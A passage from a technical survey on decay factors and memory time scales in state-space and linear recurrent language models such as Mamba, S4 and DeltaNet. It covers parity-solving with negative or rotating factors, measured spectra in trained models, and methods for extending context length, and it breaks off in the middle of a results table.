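Mamba's rates are real, so its modes decay without oscillating. Complex rates had been standard in S4, but they helped little on text. Among models with fixed decay, Gu and Dao measured a perplexity of 10.54 with complex rates and 10.56 with real ones. With selection, complex rates of −1/2 + ni, where n is the component index, gave a worse perplexity (9.16) than the same rates without the imaginary part (8.85). De and colleagues also found that complex rates had no benefit for language.

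Gu and Dao suggest that rotation suits continuous signals such as sound, which contain actual frequencies, but not text or DNA. They returned to complex rates for one experiment, on piano recordings. Real rates also take less computation. The change to real rates is convenient for integrators because the slow modes no longer rotate.

### Parity

Real, positive factors rule out some very simple computations. The standard example is parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. A perfect integrator could count the ones and let the readout decide whether the count is odd. But Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) note in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* that after t bits the count can need log₂(t + 1) bits of precision, and that the readout would have to learn a function that flips at every whole number.

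A negative factor makes the task easy. Start the state at 0 and use

$$h_t = \begin{cases} 1-h_{t-1} & \text{if the bit is 1}\\ h_{t-1} & \text{if the bit is 0.}\end{cases}$$

The decay factor is −1 at a one and 1 at a zero. The bits 1, 0, 1, 1 give the states 1, 1, 0, 1, so the state is the parity at every step. The time constant is infinite because the factor always has magnitude 1, but the state only switches between 0 and 1. A long time constant is therefore even weaker evidence of an integrator in a model that allows negative factors.

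Grazzi and colleagues prove that a linear recurrent model with finite precision and a fixed number of layers can solve parity at every length only if some layer has a negative or complex factor. They consider a string of ones. The token is the same at every step, so the factor is too. If the factor is non-negative, the state either approaches a limit or grows steadily until it exceeds what the computer can represent. In both cases the stored number eventually stops changing, while the correct answer keeps alternating. Sarrof and colleagues had already shown this result for diagonal models, and the newer proof also covers full matrices.

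Grazzi and colleagues widened the range of Mamba's factors from [0, 1] to [−1, 1]. After training on strings of up to 40 bits, the modified model had perfect accuracy on strings of up to 256 bits, where the original performed at chance. They also widened the range in DeltaNet, which multiplies its state by I − βkkᵀ, where the token determines the vector k and the number β. If k has length 1, the state along k follows the same hold-or-overwrite rule as in Mamba, with β as the gate, and the state perpendicular to k is unchanged. Allowing β to reach 2 allows a factor of −1 along k, so a token can flip the state in that direction without changing the rest. Modified models with up to 1.3 billion parameters trained stably and did about as well on language as the originals, and DeltaNet improved on code and mathematics.

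Khavari, Shakerinava and colleagues (2025), in *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs*, prove that a diagonal model cannot solve parity by stacking S4D layers, which have complex factors, with Mamba layers, whose factors depend on the token. An S4D mode with a factor near −1 flips sign at every token, so it can follow parity on a string of ones, but on mixed strings it flips at the zeros too. On the string 010101..., a Mamba layer multiplies its state over each pair of tokens by the product of two non-negative numbers, which is also non-negative, so the state settles as it does on a string of ones.

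In one experiment, two-layer models were trained to compute parity on 8-bit strings and then tested on strings of up to 10,000 bits. A model combining S4D and Mamba layers scored 100% in training but 50%, or chance, on the longer strings. Mamba alone had the same results and S4D alone nearly the same, while a conventional nonlinear recurrent network scored 100% on both. Short training strings evidently allow solutions that don't work on longer ones, so accuracy at the training length is weak evidence that a model has learned to track a state.

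### Rotation that depends on the token

A negative factor can only flip a state's sign. To count modulo 3 with separate modes, a model needs a factor such as e^(2πi/3), which rotates the state by a third of a circle. Mamba-3 therefore reintroduces complex factors and computes each rotation angle θₜ from the token. It can solve parity by rotating the state by π at each 1 and not rotating it at each 0.

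The computation stays almost as cheap as with real factors. Let φₜ be the sum of all the angles up to token t, and describe the state in coordinates that turn along with it, so that qₜ = e^(−iφₜ)hₜ. With Mamba-2's simpler input rule, the update becomes

$$q_t = e^{\Delta_t a_t}\,q_{t-1} + e^{-i\varphi_t}\,\Delta_t\,b_t\,x_t .$$

The decay factor is real again, and the rotation has moved into the input and readout weights. Transformers use the same device to mark positions, under the name of rotary embedding, but there the angles follow a fixed schedule. In the turning coordinates, each mode of Mamba-3 is a leaky integrator. What it adds up depends on how far the earlier tokens have turned it: two identical inputs cancel if an odd number of ones lies between them in the parity example. (Mamba-3 also splits each token's input between two consecutive steps, which doesn't alter the decay factors.)

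Lahoti and colleagues trained the models on short sequences and tested them on longer ones. The scores are percentages, scaled so that guessing gives about 0.

| Model | Parity | Modular arithmetic | Modular arithmetic with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 0.9 | 47.8 | 0.9 |
| Mamba-3 without rotation | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Mamba-3 with fixed angles | 1.6 | 20.7 | 2.6 |
| Mamba-3 | 100 | 98.5 | 87.8 |
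| Gated DeltaNet, factors from −1 to 1 | 100 | 99.3 | 93.5 |

The third row supports Khavari and colleagues' argument, since rotation helps little unless it depends on the token. Lahoti and colleagues say that Mamba-2 does no better than guessing on the arithmetic tasks, but this is true only of the arithmetic task with brackets.

It is less clear that ordinary text requires complex factors. At 1.5 billion parameters, the basic Mamba-3 averaged 56.4% on seven language benchmarks, compared with 55.7% for Mamba-2 and 55.8% for Gated DeltaNet. Mamba-3 differs from Mamba-2 in several ways, and the main comparison of its components on text removes the new input rule and some constant terms but keeps the rotation. The small gain may therefore be unrelated to complex factors.

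## The decay rates found in trained models

The decay spectrum of a trained S4 or LRU layer is a fixed list of numbers that can be computed from its parameters. In a selective model such as Mamba, each mode gets a new decay factor at every token, so researchers who report a spectrum have to choose what to measure. They have made at least four different choices.

### Four quantities called the spectrum

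Suppose a Mamba mode has a learned rate of a = −5, sentences are 25 tokens long, and the step size is 0.4 at the first token of each sentence and 0.001 at the others.

At most tokens, the mode's decay factor is e^(−0.005), or 0.995, which corresponds to a time constant of 200 tokens. At the start of a sentence, the factor drops to 0.135. Over 100 tokens with four sentence starts, the product of the factors is only 0.02%. A mode with a constant factor would need a time constant of 12 tokens to decay as much. The learned rate alone gives the factor for a step size of 1, which is e^(−5), or about 0.007, and would suggest that the mode loses almost everything within one token.

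Some papers instead measure the Jacobian of a whole block, the matrix describing how small changes in the block's input vectors affect its output vectors. A block adds its result to its input. If the current token affects that result only through this mode, with a total weight of −0.001, and the gates stay fixed, the eigenvalue is 1 − 0.001 = 0.999. The usual formula then gives a time constant of 1,000, measured in blocks rather than tokens.

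| Quantity | Value in the example | Memory it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Learned rate alone | 0.007 | 0.2 tokens |
| Rate times step size, at most tokens | 0.995 | 200 tokens |
| Product over 100 tokens | 0.0002 | 12 tokens |
| Eigenvalue of the block's Jacobian | 0.999 | 1,000 blocks |

The fraction of an input that a mode still holds is the product of the per-token decay factors applied since that input. In S4 and the LRU, this factor is the same at every token, so its value is enough to calculate the product over any distance. For Mamba, *Sessa* (2026) proves that if the sum of the step sizes over every span grows in proportion to the span's length, the influence of an old input falls exponentially with its distance.

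Step size alone is sometimes used as a measure of memory. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025), for example, treats smaller step sizes as a sign of longer memory. This works for comparing tokens within one mode but not for comparing different modes. A mode with a rate of −0.001 and a step size of 1 has a time constant of 1,000 tokens, while one with a rate of −16 and a step size of 0.001 has a time constant of about 62 tokens.

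### Where training moves the decay factors

*Eigenvalues as a Metric for Memory Dynamics in Sequence Models* (Rickenbach, Trisovic and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest comparison so far. It compares the per-token factors of six architectures before and after training on five tasks. The architectures are S4, the LRU, Mamba-2 and three forms of attention (standard softmax, linear and norm).

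Attention has no decay factors in the ordinary sense, but one can rewrite it as a recurrence that has them. Attention divides its weighted sum of past tokens by a normalizer η, and in the rewritten form the whole state is multiplied at each token by

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\eta_{t-1}}{\eta_t} .$$

This factor can exceed 1, so a later token can reverse apparent forgetting. Over a span of tokens, the product of these factors is the normalizer at the start divided by the normalizer at the end. A near-zero factor is therefore weaker evidence of lasting forgetting in attention than in Mamba, where no factor exceeds 1 and a decayed state cannot grow back.

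In S4, the factors' magnitudes started mainly between 0.5 and 1, and training moved them into a sharp peak around 1 on every task and in every layer. The factors remained spread around a circle in the complex plane, so most of these long-lived modes rotate and are not integrators. Rickenbach and colleagues say their plots of the complex factors need further study. The LRU's factors started close to 1 but often drifted away from their starting values, most clearly on ListOps and images.

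The table gives scores for four of the models. In the recall task, the model reads 64 key-value pairs in a 512-token sequence and has to return the values. The last column is perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better, and the other columns are percentages.

| Model | Images | Film reviews | ListOps | Recall | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 89.0 | 81.5 | 55.5 | below 1.5 | 74.3 |
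| LRU | 68.9 | 86.1 | 40.1 | below 1.5 | 60.9 |
| Mamba-2 | 66.6 | 86.8 | 53.9 | above 99 | 40.1 |
| Softmax attention | 32.8 | 62.1 | 39.7 | above 99 | 34.4 |

On images, reviews and ListOps, the models that did well had most of their decay factors near 1, at least in the first layer. On recall and language, the better models also had many factors near zero. Rickenbach and colleagues conclude that tasks that need long memory favour factors near 1, while tasks that need selective forgetting favour factors near zero.

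The pattern is plausible, but the comparison cannot show that the near-zero factors solve the recall task. S4 and the LRU also use the same input weights for every token, so they can't store tokens selectively. Linear and norm attention failed at recall too, although their factors do depend on the token. The LRU scored about 20 points lower on images and ListOps than Orvieto and colleagues had reported. Rickenbach and colleagues kept the models similar in size and did not tune each one fully for each task, so the LRU's drift may be partly due to poor training.

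Their changes to the architectures are more informative. When they put a short convolution, which mixes neighbouring tokens, in front of each layer, the factors moved towards zero. Mamba-2 and softmax attention could then solve the recall task with one layer. Without the convolution, both needed two layers, the first mostly retaining information and the second mostly forgetting it. Adding an explicit gate to a layer's output moved the factors away from zero in attention models on reviews and recall, presumably because the gate was discarding information instead. They also fixed the step size for Mamba-2's decay but let its input weights vary. All its factors then stayed close to 1, and it performed much like S4 on ListOps.

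The spectrum of a recurrence depends on what the rest of the network does, and models can solve the same task with quite different decay factors. Models with similar spectra can also differ widely in accuracy. Rickenbach and colleagues examined a softmax attention model that other researchers had pretrained and then trained on images and reviews. It was far more accurate than the models trained from scratch, but its spectrum closely resembled theirs. Rickenbach and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches the model to forget at the right tokens. A histogram of decay factors can't show this because it leaves out which token each factor belongs to.

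The histograms are also too coarse to identify integrators. When Rickenbach and colleagues relate the spectrum to performance, they count every factor between 0.7 and 1 as retention. A factor of 0.7 has a time constant of only 2.8 steps, so a model could have all its factors in this range and still retain almost nothing from the beginning of a sentence by the end.

The paper lists some limitations. All the models did rather poorly on ListOps, so a spectrum that suits the task may never have emerged. The main plots show only one head of each model, though the other heads and three further random seeds gave similar plots. The analysis covers one component at a time, while other components also affect what information the network retains.

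### Does a low factor mark an unimportant token?

Rickenbach and colleagues also asked whether the factor at a token reveals how much that token matters. They took images that a norm attention model had classified correctly and replaced some of the pixels with grey. In one condition they chose pixels with low factors in the first layer, in another pixels with factors close to 1, and in a third random pixels, always the same number per image. Masking the pixels with factors near 1 caused about five times as many errors as masking those with low factors. White, black and inverted pixels gave similar results. (The main text gives the number of images as 890, and the appendix gives it as 790.)

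They expected this result because, in their account, the influence of a token with a low factor fades quickly, but their formula does not imply that. It multiplies the input at token j by the factors from token j + 1 onwards. The factor at token j shrinks what the state held before that token arrived, not what the token adds. The result is therefore an empirical correlation that still needs an explanation. One possibility is that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar factors.

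The masking test used only an attention model, so the correlation may not hold in selective recurrent models and could even reverse. In a Mamba mode with a = −1, the tokens with the lowest decay factors enter the state most strongly.

### Retention measured on real text

Wang (2026), in *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling*, measured the product of the decay factors directly. The model has 130 million parameters and a single recurrent layer. At each token it updates one state vector, and it also has a matrix memory with 15 heads, each of which computes its own decay factor from the current state. Wang ran the trained model on new text, multiplied each head's factors together, and recorded how many tokens it took for the product to fall to 1/e. (The paper calls this a half-life, but it is the time constant.)

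Six of the 15 heads had retention times of 1 to 3 tokens, and the other nine had times of 5 to 322 tokens. All 15 have the same architecture, and the design doesn't assign them different time scales, so the differences came from training.

Wang describes the heads as a fast pool and a slow pool, but the numbers also fit a continuous spread, since the gap between the pools is less than a factor of two and the slow pool alone spans a factor of 64. In that respect, the heads are more like the wide range of time constants that a power law requires than like a short-term memory beside one long-term integrator.

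The 322-token figure is also an upper estimate of how long the slowest head keeps an item. The memory uses a DeltaNet-style update, in which each write also erases part of what the model had stored under similar keys. The product of the decay factors does not include this erasure, so an item in a slow head can disappear long before decay would remove it.

Wang also compared the state vector at one token with the state many tokens later. Their cosine similarity was still about 0.65 at a distance of 1,500 tokens, but almost all of this came from a constant component that is easy to mistake for memory. This component is present in nearly every state and favours common tokens such as "the" and the comma. After Wang subtracted each sequence's average, the similarity was 0.31 between neighbouring states and fell to about zero by 256 tokens.

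The single-layer model's perplexity was 18.06, compared with 16.05 for a 12-layer transformer and 15.34 for a 10-layer Gated DeltaNet of the same size. A single-layer model without the matrix memory had a perplexity of 23.51, so the memory as a whole clearly helps. Wang did not test the model with the slow heads removed, so whether they help is unknown. Wang also trained each model only once and included no single-layer Mamba or Gated DeltaNet for comparison, so the spread of time scales may be specific to this design.

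### Mamba's step sizes and human reading times

Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues (2026, *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times*) treated Mamba's step sizes as the time the model spends on each word, and tested whether they predict how long people spend on the same words. They averaged the step sizes over all channels in a layer and fitted regressions to two sets of reading data. In Natural Stories, 181 people read ten stories one word at a time, pressing a key to see the next word. In OneStop, 180 people read 30 articles while a device tracked their eyes.

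On Natural Stories, the best layer of a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba explained 22% of the variance in reading times, about the same as the 21% explained by surprisal (a measure of how unexpected a word is) computed with GPT-2. On OneStop, the best layers explained only 1% to 4%.

Simpler predictors account for much of the 22%. Word length, word frequency, position and GPT-2 surprisal together explain about 53% of the variance in reading times on Natural Stories, and adding the step sizes of the best layer raises this to about 54%. The improvement is statistically significant in 26 of the model's 64 layers, so the step sizes add a little information about reading times.

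Large step sizes erase old state. In most layers of the smaller Mamba-130M, step sizes rise at the beginning of a sentence and when a large grammatical phrase begins or ends, so these layers apparently discard some of their old state at those points. Step sizes in layers 16 and 17 (of 24) change much less at sentence boundaries, and these two layers also best predict reading times on Natural Stories.

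Yamamoto and colleagues then tested each layer's role in a retrieval task. The model reads a six-digit number, followed by several hundred tokens of repetitive filler, and has to reproduce the number. They disabled one layer at a time by setting its input weights to zero, which keeps its state at zero. Accuracy fell markedly when the disabled layer was 0, 7, 13, 16 or 17. With layer 17 disabled, accuracy was 0% even at a total length of 600 tokens. These results are consistent with layers 16 and 17 storing information over long ranges, but the intervention removes a layer's fast modes along with its slow ones. Yamamoto and colleagues also note that the affected layers may simply be essential for processing text in general.

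Finally, they plotted a histogram of e^a, which they describe as an indicator of how well a layer retains information. Across the whole model, the values peak near zero, but layers 16 and 17 have more values near 0.5. If we read these values as decay factors, they would mean that hardly any mode in Mamba retains information for more than a few tokens.

The histogram leaves out the step size, which makes the memory look much too short. When the step size is 0.001, a mode with e^a = 0.05 is multiplied by 0.997 at each token. Its time constant is about 330 tokens, but the histogram places it near zero. The peak near zero is also weak evidence about the effect of training, because with Mamba's usual starting rates of −1 to −16, 14 of the 16 components in every channel have e^a below 0.05 before training.

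For the same reason, the larger values in layers 16 and 17 are only weak evidence of longer memory. At equal step sizes, a mode with e^a = 0.5 lasts more than four times as long as one with 0.05. But step sizes differ between layers, and a few large steps can outweigh this advantage.

### The rates in Mamba-370M

In *Infrared Universality of Collective Dynamics across Transformer and State-Space Architectures*, Chae (2026) measured the learned rates, the rates multiplied by the step size, and the eigenvalues of block Jacobians, all in the public Mamba-370M, which has 48 layers and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Each layer has 2,048 channels with 16 components each, or 32,768 modes.

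The magnitudes of the learned rates ranged from about 10⁻⁵ to more than 10⁴. Most lay in the middle of this range, and few were at the slow end. All 48 layers had broadly similar distributions. If the model started from Mamba's usual values of 1 to 16, training spread the rates over nine orders of magnitude, even though adjusting the step sizes alone could have changed the model's memory.

Chae then multiplied the rates by the step sizes that layer 24 computed for real tokens. The products ranged from about 10⁻⁷ to more than 10⁴. The step sizes were mostly small, which supports the point that a histogram of e^a understates Mamba's memory.

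A rate of 10⁻⁷ per token would correspond to a time constant of ten million tokens, but these measurements don't show that Mamba-370M retains information for that long. The longest sequences had 512 tokens. More importantly, Chae pools the rates of all modes at all tokens, so the extreme values may belong to modes that hold their state at one token and lose it at the next. Calculating a retention time would require adding up each mode's rates over consecutive tokens.

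The density of modes changes only slowly with the decay rate between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻². There would therefore be about ten times as many modes with rates between 10⁻³ and 10⁻² (time constants of 100 to 1,000 tokens) as between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ (1,000 to 10,000 tokens), because the first interval is ten times as wide. Geometric spacing would put the same number of modes in both intervals.

A flat density can still produce a power-law response that falls roughly as 1/k, but only if the input and readout weights are roughly equal across modes. These spectra don't include those weights.

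### Why a block's Jacobian does not measure memory over time

Chae's main claims concern the Jacobian of a complete block. The density of its slow modes was nearly flat, rising slightly towards lower rates as λ^(−0.17), where λ here is the rate −ln|ζ| of an eigenvalue ζ. Pythia-410M, a transformer, had a similar spectrum, with an exponent of about −0.1. Chae reads this as evidence that very different architectures develop a common kind of long memory, and connects it with Cognitive Field Theory, a physical theory Chae had proposed earlier.

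The measurement itself seems sound. Repeating it in double precision gave nearly the same spectrum, and the exponent changed little between 64 and 512 tokens. The difficulty is in calling it memory, which a sequence of two tokens is enough to show. Let a block have one mode with decay factor λ, input weight b and readout weight c, and let it add its result to its input. If the weights are the same at both tokens, the Jacobian is

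$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1+cb & 0 \\ c\lambda b & 1+cb \end{pmatrix} .$$

The bottom-left entry is the effect of the first token on the second output. This is the block's memory, and the only entry that contains the decay factor. The top-right entry is zero because the first output can't depend on the second token. A matrix with zeros above its diagonal has its diagonal entries as eigenvalues, so both eigenvalues are 1 + cb. Changing λ from 0.999 to 0 would erase the memory without changing the eigenvalues.

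The same holds for a full block and a sequence of any length. Chae proves this in an appendix and uses it to speed up the computation, since the eigenvalues of the full Jacobian can be found from each token's effect on its own output. Chae also acknowledges that the discarded entries carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Those are the entries needed to study memory. Longer sequences mainly add more samples of the same-token effects, which helps explain why the exponent stabilizes.

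The eigenvalues describe how a small change to a token's vector would grow or shrink if the same block were applied repeatedly. This repetition is hypothetical, because each of the 48 blocks has its own Jacobian. Chae's power law should hold between about 20 and 10,000 applications of the block, and most of that range is far beyond the network's depth. Eigenvalues near 1 are also unsurprising when a block adds its result to its input, because any direction the block barely changes has an eigenvalue near 1. This could explain the similarity between Mamba and the transformer without any shared principle of memory.

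The physical theory also requires a feedback loop, in which a collective variable excites slow modes and later receives their delayed response. Chae points out that a standard state-space recurrence has no such loop, because it only filters its input. A density of eigenvalues cannot show that the complete block has a feedback loop.

### What holds across the measures

In most of these models, training moves the decay factors far from their starting values, but not always in the same direction. In S4, their magnitudes moved towards 1. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports the opposite in a language model outside the state-space family, where some units keep a fading record of whether a feature has occurred. The decay factors of these units started at about 0.99, a half-life of 69 tokens. After training, the median half-life was 1.5 tokens, and no unit's record was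 close to permanent.

Evidence from language models also suggests a mixture of fast and slow forgetting, with many components losing their contents within a few tokens. The clumping Cao reports in Mamba-2 does not contradict this, because it concerns only the learned rate. The wide range in Mamba-370M remains after multiplying by the step size, though it also comes from single tokens.

It is unclear how many modes act as integrators over hundreds or thousands of tokens. To find out, one would have to measure the product of each mode's decay factors in a large pretrained model over long stretches of ordinary text. The closest available measurement is Wang's, which covers 15 heads of a small model. The slowest-decaying head retains information for about a sixth of the 2,048-token training sequence.

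## What happens when slow modes are changed

A decay spectrum can correlate with performance without causing it, so some researchers have changed the decay factors of trained models, or fixed a few of them before training, and measured the effect. Most of these experiments began because Mamba models fail on texts much longer than those they trained on, even though they can in principle read texts of any length. Some researchers attribute this failure to memory that fades too quickly, and others to memory that does not fade enough.

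### Too much content in a fixed state

*Stuffed Mamba* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that Mamba-2 forgets too little. The evidence comes from passkey retrieval, in which a model must repeat a five-digit number hidden in a long filler text. All but the smallest model found nearly every passkey in texts of up to 8,000 tokens, their training length. Beyond 16,000 tokens they found few or none, even when the passkey was close to the end. Fading alone would not explain this, because it would lose the oldest passkeys first and keep the recent ones.

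The explanation starts from how a Mamba-2 head stores things. At each token i, the head adds the input xᵢ to its state along a direction given by the input weights bᵢ, a vector of 128 numbers. To recover what token s stored, the head reads along the direction bₛ and gets

$$y_t = r_{s,t}\,(b_s\cdot b_s)\,x_s + \sum_{i\ne s} r_{i,t}\,(b_s\cdot b_i)\,x_i ,$$

where r is the product of the decay factors since each token arrived. The first term is the stored item and the sum is interference from everything else. There is no interference if all the directions are at right angles, but a space of 128 dimensions has room for only 128 such directions.

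Suppose the directions are random unit vectors and nothing decays. After 8,000 tokens, the interference is typically about eight times as large as the item, and it keeps growing. With a time constant of 1,000 tokens, it levels off at about twice the size of a recent item, however long the text. Trained models learn their directions and write selectively, so their interference will be lower, but decay limits it in the same way.

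Chen and colleagues then found that three of the first eight heads in layer 38 of Mamba-2 370M retained more than 99.7% of the first token's contribution after 8,000 tokens. That corresponds to a time constant of at least 2.6 million tokens, compared with 322 for the slowest head in Wang's single-layer model. Over the length of a training text, these heads are practically perfect integrators, though they may accumulate little if their step sizes are tiny.

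The researchers also fed the model a text of only line breaks. Past the training length, the mean and variance of the state rose sharply in some heads, mostly because of a few outlier channels. An integrator with a constant input would grow steadily, so the sudden rise suggests that something else changed too, perhaps the step sizes or the features from earlier layers.

### Making a trained model forget

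If too much retention causes the failure, forcing the model to forget should help. Chen and colleagues tried this in two ways without retraining. In the first, they multiplied every decay factor by 0.9999, which limits all time constants to 10,000 tokens, and every input weight by 0.75. In the second, they used the fact that the state is a sum. Subtracting the state from w tokens ago, after multiplying it by the decay since then, leaves exactly the contributions of the last w tokens:

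$$h_t^{(w)} = h_t - r_{t-w,\,t}\,h_{t-w} .$$

Both changes reduced the model's loss on long texts. The sliding window gives better evidence because it leaves recent contributions unchanged. The first method also weakens every write, and it worsened predictions on short texts.

In the same comparison, a method that Peiyuan Zhang published in 2023 also helped on long texts, even though it makes every mode decay more slowly. The method divides all the step sizes by a constant. Smaller step sizes also weaken the writes, so reducing the load on the state may matter more than faster forgetting.

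### Why training does not teach forgetting

Mamba-2 has a forgetting mechanism that works early in training. Chen and colleagues trained a 370-million-parameter model on texts of 512 tokens and tested it at several points during training. Early versions could retrieve passkeys from texts longer than 512 tokens. With more training, retrieval improved on texts up to that length and got worse on longer ones. The training loss covers only the first 512 tokens, so it doesn't penalize the model for retaining everything if its state has room for that many.

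Training on texts that overfill the state should then teach it to forget. To test this, the researchers trained models of several sizes on texts of up to 256,000 tokens and ran them on prompts of a million tokens. They counted a model as having learned to forget if its loss never exceeded twice its maximum within the training length. The shortest training length that was enough followed a straight line,

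$$T_{\text{forget}} = 5.172\,N - 4.469 ,$$

where N is the size of the state in millions of numbers and T is in thousands of tokens (the units that fit the paper's other results). Mamba-2 370M has a state of about 13 million numbers, so it would need texts of roughly 63,000 tokens, almost eight times the length it originally trained on.

The line fits almost perfectly, but it is based on only five model sizes. The models with larger states also had more parameters, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of state size. For the 780-million-parameter model, the formula predicts about 95,000 tokens. That model still failed with training lengths below 128,000 tokens, and the researchers lacked the resources to train it on longer texts.

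A model that has learned to forget can still retain a passkey well past this threshold. The maximum text length for reliable retrieval grew exponentially with state size, and after further training the 370M model was nearly perfect at 256,000 tokens. However, the filler in this test is repetitive and takes up little room in the state, so we can't infer from this test how much of an ordinary book the model would retain over the same distance.

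### Changing the rates or the step sizes

*Mamba Modulation* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) traces the failure to the learned rates A, while earlier methods adjusted the step size Δ. Scaling A or Δ has the same effect on the decay factor, but scaling Δ also changes how strongly each token enters the state.

In the main experiments, the scaling factor apparently multiplies the logarithm of the rate's magnitude. A factor of 0.5 would then change a rate of 0.01 to 0.1 and a rate of 16 to 4. Slow modes would become faster and fast modes slower, which matches the stated aim of compressing the spectrum.

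The paper's theory supports only half of this aim. The state does grow large as decay factors approach 1, but the paper also derives that the state vanishes as they approach 0. This contradicts the update rule, under which a factor of 0 makes the state equal to the current input. The theory therefore gives no clear reason to slow down the fast modes.

Lu and colleagues also measured the state of Mamba-2 1.3B on books. The state's largest norm was about 160 for texts of up to 4,000 tokens, 876 at 8,000 and about 1,240 from 16,000 to 64,000. Perplexity rose from 116 to 1,479 over that last range. The failure coincides with an oversized state, but the state's size alone cannot explain why perplexity kept rising after the norm levelled off.

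The scaling factors were fitted with the procedure from MambaExtend, an earlier method that scales Δ. The procedure sets one factor per layer by trial and error on 20 sample texts and leaves all other parameters unchanged. The table gives perplexity on books.

| Model | Change | 2,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 1.3B | None | 9.5 | 116 | 634 | 1,479 |
| | Same factor on A in all layers | 11.1 | 12.7 | 12.9 | 13.2 |
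| | Fitted factors on Δ | 4.3 | 5.0 | 14.9 | 27.5 |
| | Fitted factors on A | 4.4 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Mamba 1.4B | None | 9.7 | 17.5 | 59.8 | 444 |
| | Same factor on A in all layers | 44.7 | 63.5 | 75.9 | 114 |
| | Fitted factors on Δ | 4.7 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 1,648 |
| | Fitted factors on A | 5.3 | 6.9 | 14.9 | 19.1 |

Scaling A works clearly better than scaling Δ for Mamba-2 on long texts. For the original Mamba, scaling Δ is better up to 32,000 tokens but fails badly at 64,000. On LongBench, a collection of question-answering, classification and coding tasks with long inputs, Mamba-2 2.7B averaged 8.8 unchanged, 13.6 with fitted factors on Δ and 15.0 with fitted factors on A.

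The fitted factors halve perplexity even at 2,000 tokens, where the original models already worked well. Such a large gain from fitting a few dozen numbers would be surprising, so the rows may not measure quite the same thing. Comparing the two fitted methods with each other is safer than comparing either with the unchanged model.

The row with a single factor may be more informative. In an initial test, the researchers used factors of 2 and 3. Applied directly to A, these make every mode decay two or three times as fast. If the table uses similar values, faster decay does little harm to Mamba-2 on short texts and prevents the collapse on long ones, as Chen and colleagues would predict. The same change severely harms the original Mamba at 2,000 tokens, which suggests that Mamba needed all the retention it had.

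### Memory that fades too soon

Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues (2024), in *DeciMamba*, came to the opposite diagnosis from the original Mamba. In most layers of Mamba-130M, the sum of the step sizes, which sets how much a mode forgets, grew in proportion to the length of the text. In layers 16 and 17, which have the longest reach, it grew exponentially. The average step size in these layers must therefore increase on longer texts, so old content disappears faster than it would if the usual decay simply continued. (These are also two of the layers that Yamamoto and colleagues found essential for retrieving a number.)

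DeciMamba removes tokens before they reach the long-range layers, keeping only those with the largest average step size over all channels. After fine-tuning on texts of 2,000 tokens, Mamba-130M could retrieve passkeys from texts of up to 16,000 tokens, and the DeciMamba version from texts of up to 128,000. In another test, after both had learned to pick the right document out of 11, Mamba's accuracy with 100 documents was 5.7% and DeciMamba's was 37.0%.

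*LongMamba* (Ye, Xia and colleagues, 2025), a different method from Zhang's despite the name, changes only some of a layer's channels, which it calls global. A channel is global if the product of its decay factors over the training length is above a threshold. When a token's step size in a global channel is below a cutoff, LongMamba sets the decay factor to 1 and the input to 0, so the state passes through unchanged. It chooses the cutoff so that the total decay over the long text matches the channel's total decay in training.

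On LongBench-E, a version of LongBench with more evenly distributed lengths, this method raised the average score of Mamba-1.4B from 8.4% to 17.3%, compared with 13.4% for DeciMamba. Mamba-2 1.3B improved from 8.2% to 17.3%. With Zamba2, a hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention, accuracy on one retrieval task at 32,000 tokens rose from 0% to 73%. But accuracy fell from 13.7% to 0.7% when the task was to name the most frequent words in a 16,000-token text. That task requires counting words across the whole text, which skipping tokens plausibly disrupts.

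Judging by the thresholds, some of the global channels probably do not have a long memory. For Mamba-2 the threshold was 0.05 over 2,000 tokens, a time constant of about 670 tokens. For Mamba-1.4B it was 10⁻³⁰, a time constant of about 30 tokens, so a "global" channel in that model may retain almost nothing from the beginning of a training text. Ye and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the best LongBench-E scores, so those scores are probably somewhat optimistic.

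### An integrator built in by hand

The polarization method that Das and Zhu describe goes back to Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*. In each channel of a Mamba layer, they fix the rate of one state component at 0 and that of another at −1,000. The first then has a decay factor of e⁰ = 1 at every token, whatever the step size:

$$h_t = h_{t-1} + \Delta_t\,b_t\,x_t .$$

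This is a perfect integrator. The token still controls how much enters the state, but nothing can erase what is already stored. The component with rate −1,000 holds almost nothing except the current token, unless the step size is very small (at Δ = 0.001, it retains 37% of its previous state at each step).

Wang and colleagues justify the integrator with a theorem on recency, which extends Wang and Xue's result on exponential forgetting to selective models. The largest decay factor in the layer sets the rate of forgetting. The theorem doesn't show that such models have short memory, because exponential decay can be very slow. The slowest heads in Mamba-2 370M decay exponentially, but by less than 0.3% over 8,000 tokens.

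Their experiments are better evidence of a practical problem. In one, they hid a false statement in a long document, such as "the capital of France is Madrid", and asked about it. Mamba-Codestral-7B, a language model for code, answered more accurately when the statement was near the end, but position made little difference for the transformer Mistral-7B. In another, a small Mamba read images as sequences of 1,024 pixels and classified them with 67.4% accuracy. Replacing the first 32 pixels with noise lowered this to 65.8%, and replacing the last 32 lowered it to 12.6%, close to chance. Fading memory could explain the difference, but so could large step sizes at the noisy pixels, which would overwrite the state.

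The second fixed component addresses over-smoothing, the tendency of token representations to become more alike from layer to layer. Wang and colleagues argue that a layer needs both very high and very low decay factors, and that trained models have too narrow a range. In over 60% of channels, the highest and lowest factors differed by less than 0.5. This difference is a poor measure of the range of time scales, though, since factors of 0.5 and 0.999 differ by less than 0.5 but have time constants of 1.4 and 1,000 tokens.

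They tested polarization on recall of key-value pairs in sequences of 1,024 tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 64, 128 and 256 pairs.

| Fixed decay factors | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1 | 71.6 |
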